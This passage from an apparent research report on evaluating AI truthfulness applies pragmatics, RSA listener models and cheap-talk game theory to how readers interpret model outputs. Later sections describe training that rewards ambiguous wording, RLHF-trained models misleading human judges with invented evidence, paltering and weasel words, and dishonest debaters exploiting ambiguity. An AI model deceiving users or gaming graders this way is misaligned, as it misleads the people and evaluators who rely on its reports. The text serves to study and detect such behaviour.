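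Faithfulness scores have a similar problem. If the model is 75% confident and the judge scores "likely" at 0.75, the response gets a 1. But each group of readers interprets "likely" as a probability 0.15 away from the model's confidence, so the score averaged over readers is 0.85. Because this score uses absolute differences instead of squares, the error disappears when all the readings fall on the same side of the model's confidence. For example, if the model were 95% confident, both methods would give 0.80.

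The extra Brier penalty applies only to disagreement between readers. A single reader who thinks "likely" could equally well mean 0.6 or 0.9 would sensibly forecast 0.75 and receive a penalty of 0.0625. A survey that asks people for the range a word could cover will mix each reader's uncertainty about the word with disagreement between readers. To calculate the penalty, an evaluator should ask each reader for the one probability they would use to make a decision after reading the response.

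## Whether a language model is the kind of speaker these models assume

A reader who infers "some failed" from "some of the tests passed" assumes that the speaker intends to convey something and chooses words that will convey it. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have such intentions. How informatively models choose their words is easier to settle, because researchers can test it.

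### The argument that model outputs have no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, along with beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. The outputs of language models therefore have no meaning.

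Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with cases of ambiguity. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had every reason to understand it differently. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm only if the speaker is comparing him with children his age.

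Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's attitudes matter even for words that are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context, because sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves and the conventions that give them meaning are arbitrary. "Boot" refers to footwear in Canada but can also refer to part of a car in Britain. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" has to be following one country's conventions, and they argue that which one depends on the speaker's attitudes. These attitudes needn't be conscious. Sita's intention to talk about an animal consists in her thought about an animal causing her to say "bat".

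Their case against intentions in language models is based on how the models work. Software splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and gives each a number, so "bat" enters the model in the same form whichever meaning it has. The model is trained to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to do that. It also chooses tokens partly at random and may contradict itself when someone repeats a question. Sita may also choose freely among several sentences, but hers all express the same thought.

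The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. Each layer of a modern language model adjusts a token's representation based on the surrounding tokens, so "bat" in a sentence about caves is soon represented differently from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Whether this amounts to having two concepts is debatable, but the representations still distinguish the two uses. Self-contradiction is also a matter of degree. A model that gives the same answer in all 20 samples is more like Sita than a model that gives a different answer each time.

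### What else could give an output its meaning

One alternative is public convention. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose reply Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, imagine a speaker called Lucy. All she has heard about Peano is a claim on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so Lucy says something false when she repeats the claim, but she is still talking about Peano. She can refer to him because she learned the name from people who use it for him. Language models learned the name from the same community's writing.

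Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this point with someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen think any intention required would have to be very slight. They admit they can't show that a model has one, but they see no clear argument that it couldn't.

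Other defenders of convention leave intentions out of their accounts. Cappelen and Dever propose that a name refers to whatever was the main source of the information a system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model might then refer to a famous boxer whenever it writes "Muhammad", even when it is giving another Muhammad his credit score. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes Reto Gubelmann's proposal that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, and that these norms leave traces in the training data.

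Convention narrows the possible meanings but often leaves more than one. English allows both meanings of "bat", so an evaluator who takes this view still has to find out how people use the sentence in a similar context.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers supply whatever meaning an output appears to have. They call this "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can learn from it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out the same sentence, the user would automatically read it as English, as though a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing makes "bat" refer to the animal in the model's reply, but that the user should read it that way because that reading is the most likely to teach them something.

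This is sensible advice for a user but not for an evaluator. Choosing the reading that would convey the most knowledge is close to scoring the most favourable reading, and that would excuse the sentence about Everest. The evaluator should instead estimate which meanings readers actually supply. Even if an output means nothing and so can't be misunderstood, a reader can still form a false belief from it. Truthfulness as Evans and colleagues define it therefore still applies, but honesty is harder to apply because it requires an intended reading.

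A defender of honesty could look for internal states that function as intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account allows this, because it treats an unconscious intention as a link between an internal representation and behaviour. Suppose researchers found a state that occurs when a model has processed a fully successful test log, and showed that changing the state changes the model's report. That state would have much of the role that Sita's thought has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that language models have such states, but experiments on a model's internals could provide evidence either way.

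| Source of meaning | What an evaluator has to estimate |
|---|---|
| The speaker's intentions, which models lack | Nothing, because the response has no correct reading |
| Public convention | How the language community uses these words in this context |
| The reader | The share of readers who adopt each reading |
| Internal states that act as intentions | Which state caused the model to choose these words |

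The RSA formula for the pragmatic listener can work under any of these views because it has no term for intention, only the prior and the probability that the speaker produces the response in each state of the world. A smoke alarm intends nothing, but someone who knows how often it sounds with and without a fire can work out what the noise indicates. Gvoždiak similarly argues that Grice's theory relies on assumptions about humans that suit language models badly, and that RSA suits them better because it treats communication as optimisation. But RSA's formula for the speaker still predicts that informative words will be more likely.

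### How informatively language models choose their words

In an early test, Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with an RSA speaker. They used 2,940 reference games, each with seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, colour, type and orientation. The prompt asked Llama to identify one piece in as few words as possible. They assembled a list of possible descriptions, some generated by Llama and others built by combining features, and compared the probabilities that Llama and the RSA speaker gave each one.

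The comparison also needed a rule for which descriptions were literally true of an object. With fixed rules, the average correlation between the two sets of probabilities was 0.303, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.736. When Llama judged which descriptions were true, the figures were 0.291 and 0.606. Much of the agreement in rankings came from separating Llama's own descriptions from the constructed ones. Among the descriptions Llama had generated, the rank correlations ranged from about −0.25 to 0.50. Llama also tended to rank descriptions that spelled out an object's features above shorter ones that would have identified it.

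Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that Llama was a good pragmatic speaker, and changing the rationality parameter α from 0.2 to 3 made no difference. But they compared Llama with a formula, and Sikos and colleagues had already found that people depart from the basic version of that formula too. The result therefore shows that the formula predicts Llama's choices poorly, but leaves open whether people would have trouble understanding Llama.

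*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes a more direct test, based on a party game. A speaker sees a pair of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and a target number between 0 and 100, then gives a short clue. A listener uses the clue to guess the number. For 75 on the scale from hot to cold, a good clue might be "early winter". The researchers recruited 708 people and used 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each.

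Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, wrote clues either directly or after reasoning step by step. A third method, RSA, generated 32 possible clues and favoured those that would lead a simulated listener to the target. The table shows the average distance between the listeners' guesses and the target.

| Source of the clue | Error with human listeners | Error with Qwen3 as the listener |
|---|---|---|
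| Qwen3, direct | 15.48 | 14.39 |
| Qwen3, step-by-step reasoning | 14.23 | 12.25 |
| Qwen3, direct with RSA | 11.92 | 7.66 |
| Qwen3, reasoning with RSA | 11.61 | 6.79 |
| People | 8.98 | 9.85 |

RSA reduced the error for human listeners by 3.56 points compared with direct answers. Qwen3 could therefore produce better clues than the ones it gave by default, whereas an ideal pragmatic speaker would have given the better clues by default. When the target was 60 on the scale from "short" to "long", its direct clue was "Jeans", and people guessed 84.4 on average. The RSA method chose "Novella", which led to an average guess of 49.0. A person had suggested "Hollywood movie", which led to 59.

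The comparison with people is harsher than it seems, because the researchers used other people's guesses to pick the best human clue for each target. An ordinary person's first clue would probably have done worse than 8.98.

The last column of the table gives a reason to be cautious about judge models. With Qwen3 as the listener, the RSA clues looked better than the human ones, but people found the RSA clues harder to interpret. The method chose clues that suited a simulated listener, so they were likely to suit a similar listener too.

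The strongest models were nearly as accurate as people at guessing the target from a clue, and their average guesses correlated above 0.9 with people's. But their guesses varied less. An evaluator who used such a model to weight the possible readings might identify the most common one and still underestimate how many readers adopt another.

### Knowing the facts without using them

Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such differences in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*. They studied exaggerations like the $1,000 kettle, and people's tendency to take "$50" as approximate and "$48" as exact. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro similar statements about kettles, watches and laptops, and asked how probable various true prices were. They then compared the models' answers, averaged over ten runs, with people's answers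 from an earlier experiment.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Question with an example of RSA-style reasoning | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| RSA calculation with the model's own priors and speaker probabilities | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The models' direct answers were too literal, and they favoured exact readings more for round numbers than for sharp ones, the opposite of what people do. But the models' estimates of how likely each price was had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with people's estimates. When Tsvilodub and colleagues instead calculated interpretations with RSA, using the models' priors, the correlation with people's interpretations rose above 0.9, although the researchers had also fitted two parameters to the human data.

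The correlations in the last row are lower because that version also used the models' estimates of what a speaker would say. To get these estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the models how likely a buyer named Bob was to state a certain price, given the true price and his goals. The models' estimates of how people choose words seem to be less accurate than their estimates of what kettles cost. However, predicting Bob's words isn't the same as reporting a price oneself, so the experiment is better evidence about language models as judges than as speakers.

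All of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may well do better, because performance in the Wavelength game rose with model size. But an evaluator can't assume that a new model chooses words as the RSA speaker would, and has to examine its answers.

### Fitting a speaker model to a language model's choices

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues estimated the goals that best explain a model's choice of words. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is given the expert's true rating, from one to five stars, and picks what the expert would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". In other versions, the model itself is the expert. The researchers counted how often each model chose each phrase for each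 rating. They also asked the models which phrases were true of which ratings, so they didn't have to assume that the models understood the phrases as people do.

They then fitted an RSA model of politeness to the counts. The speaker in this model balances informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about one or the other. The parameter φ describes the impression the speaker wants to give, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative). In an earlier study, φ was 0.49 when people were asked to be informative and 0.37 when they were asked to be kind.

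Language models responded to such instructions in the same direction but much more strongly. Letting a model reason briefly before it answered raised φ by about 0.23 when it had no special instructions. The average α was 3.5 for Anthropic's models, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's, so the fitted goals substantially influenced which phrases the models chose.

The same phrase can therefore indicate different things under different instructions. When a model calls a cake "not amazing", the cake may be much worse if the model was told to be kind than if it was told to be informative. In the general RSA formula, the instruction becomes part of the speaker type s.

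The fitted model still made sizable errors. On data held back from fitting, its average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. If the errors are differences between probabilities, 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that goals borrowed from human politeness may not be the best for describing language models. When they had smaller models generate alternatives to the eight fixed phrases, the alternatives didn't cover the full range of opinions.

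### Listeners who are unsure about the speaker

People adjust their interpretations to suit the speaker. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) showed participants sets of objects, such as a red square, a red triangle and one other, with a message that supposedly referred to one of them. The available messages included "red" and "triangle" but not "square". A careful speaker would use "triangle" for the triangle, so "red" suggests the square. Some participants believed an adult had sent the messages, and others believed a four-year-old had.

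Participants were much more likely to infer the square when they thought an adult had sent the message. Those who thought a child had sent it more often treated the two red objects as equally likely. But individuals differed a lot within each group, and Mayn and colleagues suggest this was because they held different beliefs about what children can do and reasoned in different ways.

They model this with a listener who is unsure what kind of speaker sent the message. With probability λ, the speaker always chooses the most informative message. Otherwise, the speaker picks any true message at random. Both speakers have to say "red" for the square, while only the random speaker ever says "red" for the triangle, and does so half the time. If the two objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the square after "red" is

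1 / [1 + (1 − λ)/2] = 2 / (3 − λ)

This is 0.67 for a listener who is certain the speaker is random, 0.80 at λ = 0.5, and 1 for a listener who is certain the speaker is careful. The same formula gives the weight of "some but not all" in the test report, where "some" is true in both states and "all" is true in only one.

A listener should favour the square even if the speaker chooses true messages at random, but most people don't reason this way. In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages* (Mayn, Duff and colleagues, 2025), participants learned that a simple computer program was choosing true messages at random. The correct probability for the target was 2/3. Of the 79 participants in the analysis, at least 65% consistently gave answers close to 50%, and before any training only one gave answers close to 67%. Some participants then practised listing every message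 that was true of each object. Afterwards they could do this almost perfectly, but their estimates didn't improve.

An evaluator should therefore not expect users to work out what a system's words indicate, even if the developer explains how the system chooses them. Experience with the system may help more than an explanation. Mayn and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuster and Degen in which listeners noticed that two speakers used "might" and "probably" differently and interpreted each speaker accordingly.

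### The cost of assuming the wrong speaker

An evaluator who doesn't know how carefully a system chooses its words has to decide whether it is safer to assume that the system is careful or not. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the same problem for robots that learn what people want by watching them. The robot can assume that the person is "literal" and only pursues their own goal, or "pedagogic" and also tries to teach the robot.

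They prove that when the person and the robot share the same payoff, the four combinations always rank in this order, from best to worst (ties are possible):

1. Pedagogic person, robot that assumes a pedagogic person
2. Pedagogic person, robot that assumes a literal person
3. Literal person, robot that assumes a literal person
4. Literal person, robot that assumes a pedagogic person

The proof compares each combination with the one ranked below it. For either kind of person, the best robot is the one that assumes that kind, so the first combination does at least as well as the second, and the third at least as well as the fourth. A pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would, so the second combination does at least as well as the third.

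Suppose that both states in the test report example are equally likely and that, when every test passed, the careful speaker always says "all" while the careless one says "some" half the time. After hearing "some", a listener who assumes a careful speaker gives "some but not all" a probability of 1, while one who assumes a careless speaker gives it 2/3. The table shows the average Brier penalty for the listener's forecast of whether some tests failed.

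| Actual speaker | Listener assumes a careful speaker | Listener assumes a careless speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0.056 |
| Careless | 0.250 | 0.167 |

Milli and Dragan predict this order, but their proof ranks the outcomes, not the losses caused by a wrong assumption. Part of the gap between 0.250 and 0.056 exists because careless speakers are harder to understand whatever the listener assumes. The wrong assumption alone causes a loss of 0.056 with the careful speaker and 0.083 with the careless one. Assuming too much care is still worse here, but by less than one might infer from the proof. The proof also requires a shared payoff, which an evaluator can't assume with a system trained for other rewards.

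Milli and Dragan tested the idea on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants only had to score well, while others were also teaching a learner which colours were safe. The literal robot inferred the safe colours better than the pedagogic robot did from both groups, although the difference wasn't significant for the teaching group. One reason may be that people who are trying to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in that group.

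They also show that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring its cause. In their example, an ambiguous signal came once from one state and twice from another. Two models infer which state each signal came from, starting from equal priors. The first model's probabilities match the data exactly, but it gives the ambiguous signal the same probability in both states, so it can't favour either. The second model predicts the signals less well but correctly favours the second state. The first model does worse at inference only because the second state occurred twice as often in the data, which contradicts the equal priors. With the right priors, it would have done better than the second model. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often each situation arises, as well as what a system says in it.

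### Counting what a system says in known situations

An ordinary listener has to guess how a speaker chooses words, but an evaluator can find out by running the system many times in situations where the truth is known. For the test report, this would involve four steps:

1. Prepare some projects in which every test passes and others in which only some do.
2. Have the system run the tests and report the results, with the same instructions and settings that users will have.
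3. Count how often it uses each phrase in each situation.
4. Combine these frequencies with an estimate of how often each situation arises in real use.

If f(r | i) is the share of runs in state i that produce response r, the weight is

w(i) = P(i) × f(r | i) / Σ P(j) × f(r | j)

where the sum runs over all the states j. This is the RSA listener's formula with a measured frequency in place of the theoretical speaker. The evaluator no longer has to choose α, set costs or list every alternative that the system could have used.

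Suppose a system says "some of the tests passed" in 90% of cases where all of them passed, and always says it when only some did. If the two situations are equally common, the weight of "some but not all" is

1 / (1 + 0.9) = 0.53

The basic RSA model gave 0.75 because it assumed a share of one third instead of 90%. The lower figure is also below 0.67, the minimum under Mayn and colleagues' formula for any λ. This system is less informative than one that picks a true phrase at random, so it could not be modeled as a mixture of careful and random speakers.

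A well-informed listener learns almost nothing about this system's results from "some". If all the tests pass in 80% of projects, hearing "some" raises the probability of failures only from 0.20 to 0.22. "All" is much more useful because the system never outputs it when tests have failed.

The counts don't have to be large for a common phrase. With 100 runs in which every test passed, a count of 90 has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way, 84% to 96%, gives weights between 0.51 and 0.54. Longer responses are harder to count, because a system may never produce the same paragraph twice. The evaluator has to group similar responses, preferably by wording, since grouping them by meaning would bring back the problem the counts were meant to solve.

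The result describes what a listener who knew the counts should infer, but few users know them. Suppose a survey finds that 75% of readers take this system's "some" to mean that some tests failed. If all the tests passed, the target based on readers is 0.25 and the target based on the counts is 0.47. A test of truthfulness should use 0.25. The counts are better for listeners that can learn the system's habits, such as monitoring software, and the developer can use them to see why readers go wrong. Here, readers expect the system to say "all" when it can, and it usually doesn't.

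### When the counts stop applying

A frequency measured in one setting can be wrong in another. The system might say "some" after 90% of fully successful runs on small practice projects, but after 30% in long sessions with real users. The weight of "some but not all" would then be 1/1.9 = 0.53 in practice projects and 1/1.3 = 0.77 in real use. Pooling equal numbers of runs from both settings would give 1/1.6 = 0.63, which is wrong for both. Liu and Cohan found a similar problem with hedges, whose relation to a model's confidence changed from one dataset to another.

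Murthy and colleagues found that instructions to be kind or informative changed how every family of models described a bad cake, and that some models chose differently when they could reason before answering. Their results suggest checking for differences in instructions and reasoning first. For example, counts from a neutral prompt may be misleading for a product with hidden instructions to be encouraging.

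The method also requires the evaluator to know the truth, which is easy for test results but much harder for a forecast or an unsettled scientific question. Even with test results, the counts don't separate cases where a system uses "some" loosely from cases where it misread the log and believes that a test failed. That difference matters to an evaluator judging honesty, though not to a listener who only wants to know about the tests.

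Every new version of a model needs new counts. Murthy and colleagues tracked two open models through further training on human or synthetic preferences and found that the fitted goals changed most in the first quarter of that training, so even a short update could make old counts unreliable. An evaluator can check whether the old counts still hold by repeating a small part of the original test. If the new version says "some" in only 70 of 100 fully successful runs, the difference from 90 is too large to be due to chance, and the weight rises to 1/1.7 = 0.59.

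## Training that rewards ambiguity, and questioning the system about what it meant

Counts of how a system uses its words describe the system as it was when it was tested. If the developer then trains it on the evaluator's scores, its wording shifts towards whatever scores well, including wording that scores well only because the evaluator misjudged it.

### How training spoils a calibrated target

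Suppose a shop has approved a customer's refund but hasn't sent the money. Its chatbot writes, "We have processed your refund." Of the shop's customers, 55% take this to mean that the shop has approved the refund, which is true. The other 45% think the money is on its way, which is false but more pleasing. The target, or weighted average, is 0.55. A grader who passes every response with a target above 0.5 will pass this one.

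Suppose the developer rewards the chatbot with 1 point for a pass, plus 0.5 for each customer who thinks the money is on its way, because those customers leave better ratings. The table gives the average reward per customer. The last column gives the average if the developer used the target itself instead of the pass mark.

| Response | Target | Reward with the pass mark | Reward with the target itself |
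|---|---|---|---|
| "We have approved your refund but not sent the money." | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "We have processed your refund." | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| "Your money is on its way." | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the pass mark, the ambiguous response earns the most. Training would also push the wording further towards the false reading, because a sentence that misled 49% of customers would still pass and would earn slightly more.

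Without the pass mark, ambiguity is never the best choice, because the reward changes at a constant rate as customers move from one reading to the other. Each customer who moves from the false reading to the true one adds 1 point but removes the 0.5 bonus for a pleased customer, so the clear, true response scores highest. If that bonus were above 1, the clear falsehood would score highest instead.

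Dropping the pass mark doesn't help if the weights are wrong, and training can make them wrong even if the evaluator doesn't change. Suppose the evaluator gives the true reading a weight of 0.55 in every sentence of a certain kind. These sentences fall into two equal groups. In the first, 75% of customers adopt the true reading, and in the second, only 35% do. If the chatbot uses both groups equally often, the weights are right on average. But the second group pleases more customers and gets the same target, so training favours it. If 90% of the chatbot's responses come from the second group after training, the share of customers who adopt the true reading falls to 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.39, while the evaluator still predicts 0.55.

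The same thing happens when nobody rewards pleasing customers. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 wordings, each of which 55% of customers would read correctly. The evaluator estimates that share for each draft, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the chatbot sends the wording with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.80. With only ten drafts, it would average about 0.70. In both cases, 55% of customers would read the chosen wording correctly, and the excess in the estimate is due entirely to error.

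An evaluator is therefore calibrated only for a particular set of responses. After each round of training, the evaluator has to survey new readers about the new responses. It also helps to keep some of the survey results out of the reward, because a developer who trains on all of them has none left for an independent check.

### Choosing words to suit a listener model

In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) described cartoon scenes by drafting many captions and keeping the best. They trained one small model to write captions and another to guess which of two scenes a caption described. For each target scene, the system drafted captions and chose the one most likely to lead the second model to the right scene.

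They foresaw the danger in this. A learned listener is imperfect, so a speaker that optimises against it might find sentences that draw exactly the right response from the listener model and no longer resemble human language. As a safeguard, they scored each caption d for a scene x by

score(d) = S(d | x)^k × L(x | d)^(1 − k)

where S is the probability that the caption model would write d, L is the probability that the listener model picks the right scene, and k sets the balance. At k = 0 only the listener counts.

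People then played the listener's part. They identified the scene most often at k = 0, but the captions were less fluent. Raising k to just 0.02 restored nearly all the fluency and reduced accuracy only slightly. With that setting and 100 drafts per caption, people picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier method and 64% for the caption model alone.

On a separate set of scenes, accuracy with human listeners rose from 66% with one draft to 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. Extra drafts should eventually have made people's guesses worse if the system had been exploiting quirks of the listener model, so the experiment is better evidence for the safeguard than for the danger. It also used only two scenes at a time and a fixed listener model.

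Training the listener along with the speaker removes that anchor. Suppose a speaker model reports on tests, a listener model guesses the results, and both earn a point when the guess is right. If the pair came to use "some" when every test passed and "all" when only some did, they would still earn every point, just as either of Lewis's two lantern codes would have worked. A person reading the reports would be wrong every time. This can happen even though neither model gains by deceiving anyone, because the reward doesn't depend on what the words mean in English.

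Andreas and Klein also trained a model to imitate the captions that their combined system chose, hoping to get the same result without the drafting. The imitator scored 69%, barely better than the original caption model, while the combined system scored 83%. They suggest that the imitator may have been too simple, or that its training scenes were too easy to tell apart. In either case, an evaluator can't assume that a model has learned to write clearly just because its training text was chosen for clarity.

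### Cheap talk

So far, the speaker has either wanted the listener to be right or not cared. Economists have also studied speakers who want the listener to be slightly wrong. In their models of "cheap talk", the speaker can send a message without penalty and nobody can check it. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists cheap talk among the tools for predicting what AI systems will reveal.

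The main result, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), is that when the speaker's and listener's interests differ, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem still holds.

Suppose a coding model knows what share x of a customer's requirements its program meets, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The customer reads the model's message and forms an estimate y, with a loss of (x − y)², so the best estimate is the average of the values of x that fit the message. Training has left the model with a loss of (x + b − y)², which is smallest when the customer's estimate is b above the truth. In this example, b is 1/20, or 5 percentage points.

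Exact reports can't stay informative under these incentives, as *Strategic Information Transmission* (Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji, 1992), a guide to solving such games by computer, shows. If the customer believed every number, the model would report x + b. A customer who knew this would subtract b, here 5 points. The model would then add 10 points instead, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

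Ranges can survive because a small exaggeration isn't available. A model that wants to overstate its work has to jump to the next range, which may overshoot. At the border between two ranges, the model must be indifferent between the two messages, so the estimate it would like has to lie halfway between the two estimates that the customer would form. If x(n) is the nth border, this condition simplifies to

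x(n + 1) = 2x(n) − x(n − 1) + 4b

which appears in the lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*. It means that each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 in this case. Four ranges would need lengths of more than 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which already add up to 1.2 and can't fit between 0 and 1. Three will fit:

| Message | Share of requirements met | Customer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
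| "Poor" | 0–13% | 7% |
| "Fair" | 13–47% | 30% |
| "Good" | 47–100% | 73% |

A model's preference for estimates just 5 points too high thus reduces an unlimited vocabulary to three usable words. The word this preference most favors is also the vaguest, covering more than half the scale.

The loss of detail hurts both sides. The customer's typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is 13 points. The customer's estimate is typically 14 points from the model's target. If the customer could see the exact share, that distance would be only 5 points, so the model would do better if it were unable to exaggerate.

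The next table applies the same formula to other biases, assuming the speaker and listener use as many messages as the bias allows.

| Bias | Most messages that can be told apart | Listener's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 1 | 29 points |
| 20 points | 2 | 25 points |
| 5 points | 3 | 13 points |
| 1 point | 7 | 6 points |
| 0.1 points | 22 | 2 points |

They may also use fewer messages than this. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that every game of this kind with an equilibrium also has a "babbling" one, in which the speaker's signals have no connection with the facts and the listener ignores them. An example is the sexton always hanging one lantern.

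### Where the cheap-talk model fits a trained system

The theorem assumes a wary listener who knows the size of the bias, but many users aren't wary. The theory predicts vague answers when listeners have learned to discount what they're told, and exaggerated answers when they haven't. If the customer takes every number at face value, the coding model reports its true share plus 5 points, and the customer is off by at most 5 points, compared with 13 for the wary customer.

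A bias of 5 points also assumes that the coding model's preferred estimate depends on the truth, rising and falling with x but staying slightly above it. A system rewarded whenever a grader passes its answer has the same preference whatever the facts are. Sobel shows that when every speaker prefers the same response from the listener, cheap talk conveys nothing, because they would all send whichever message produced that response. In his example, workers in a labour market can announce how skilled they are. They all announce the top skill, so employers ignore the announcements and pay everyone the same.

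Facts that come in a few distinct steps are easier to report honestly. Dickhaut and colleagues consider a case with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. With a bias of half a step, the speaker can report every state truthfully, since claiming the next state up would bring no gain. With a bias of two steps, the speaker can convey nothing. With payoffs that correspond to a bias of one step, the only individual state the speaker can credibly report is state 1, the worst. A grader can apply the same logic to a system that tends to overstate its work, and treat "none of the tests passed" as more believable than "nearly all of them did".

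Comparisons can be credible when absolute claims aren't. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and only wants to make a sale. The seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer, who will buy at most one. The buyer would learn nothing from "Both are excellent." But the seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, and a truthful ranking raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a system that seeks approval might still rank two of its own claims honestly by how likely they are to be true. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because the seller in the example doesn't care which good the buyer chooses. Even a slight preference could determine which one the seller ranks higher.

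The largest difference between the economic models and AI may be that a developer can change the bias, b. AISI notes that most economic models hold the speaker's goals fixed, whereas reinforcement learning can change an AI system's goals in response to what it has said. Reducing the bias from 5 points to 1 would raise the number of usable messages from three to seven. Training on customer ratings could just as easily increase the bias.

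### What training on human approval has done

Two studies of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, suggest that it can move in that direction. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on human judges. The judges had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers were about long reading passages and others were computer programs.

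After RLHF, the models got better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the judges' simple tests.

This is evidence that training on approval can spoil approval as a measure, much as the chatbot spoiled its evaluator's weights. It is weaker evidence about ambiguity, because the judges said whether an answer was right, not what they took it to claim. A wrong answer with only one possible reading could have fooled them. The judges also worked under a time limit, and might have caught more of the errors if they'd had an hour.

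*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly. It distinguishes four ways of speaking without regard for the truth: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a definite commitment, as in "some experts believe this may help". Paltering is using true statements to give a false impression. For example, when a customer asks whether an investment fund is risky, a model might mention only its excellent past returns, which may be accurate but wrongly suggest that the risk is low.

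Liang and colleagues built a test with 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, and also used existing sets of questions. They found that RLHF made these ways of speaking markedly more common. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering particularly increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In political contexts, weasel words were the main strategy.

They also propose an index of how little a model's statements depend on what it appears to believe. A model at the top of the index makes the same claim whatever it believes, like the babbling speaker in the cheap-talk model. The babbling speaker does little harm because the listener ignores it, but a customer who trusts the fund's sales assistant may act on what it says.

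Evaluators need to treat weasel words and paltering differently. Weasel words, as in "Some experts believe this may help", leave the claim open, and an evaluator can list its possible readings and weight them. Paltering, as in the answer about past returns, states one claim clearly and implies another. An evaluator who grades only the stated claim will give that answer full marks, and training on those marks will produce more answers like it.

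### Making a debater commit to a meaning

A natural response is to ask the system what it meant and hold it to its reply. Researchers have tried this most carefully in work on debate, a proposed way for people to judge answers they couldn't check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which has the better case.

Barnes and Christiano tested the idea around 2020, with people playing the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means available. A judge who knew less physics had to choose between them. The aim was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. But dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, according to *Cognitive Science*, another of AISI's research agendas.

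They shifted between two senses of a term. In a simple example, there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a debater who wants to show that there are five can claim that three lie "between 0 and 5" and two lie "between 5 and 10".

| What "between" means | Are the two claims true? | Do they imply five primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Both end points count | Yes | No, because each claim counts the number 5 |
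| Only the upper end point counts | No, the second range contains only 7 | Yes |

No single sense of "between" makes the whole argument work. The debater says that both end points count if the opponent attacks the second claim, but that only the upper one counts if the opponent attacks the addition.

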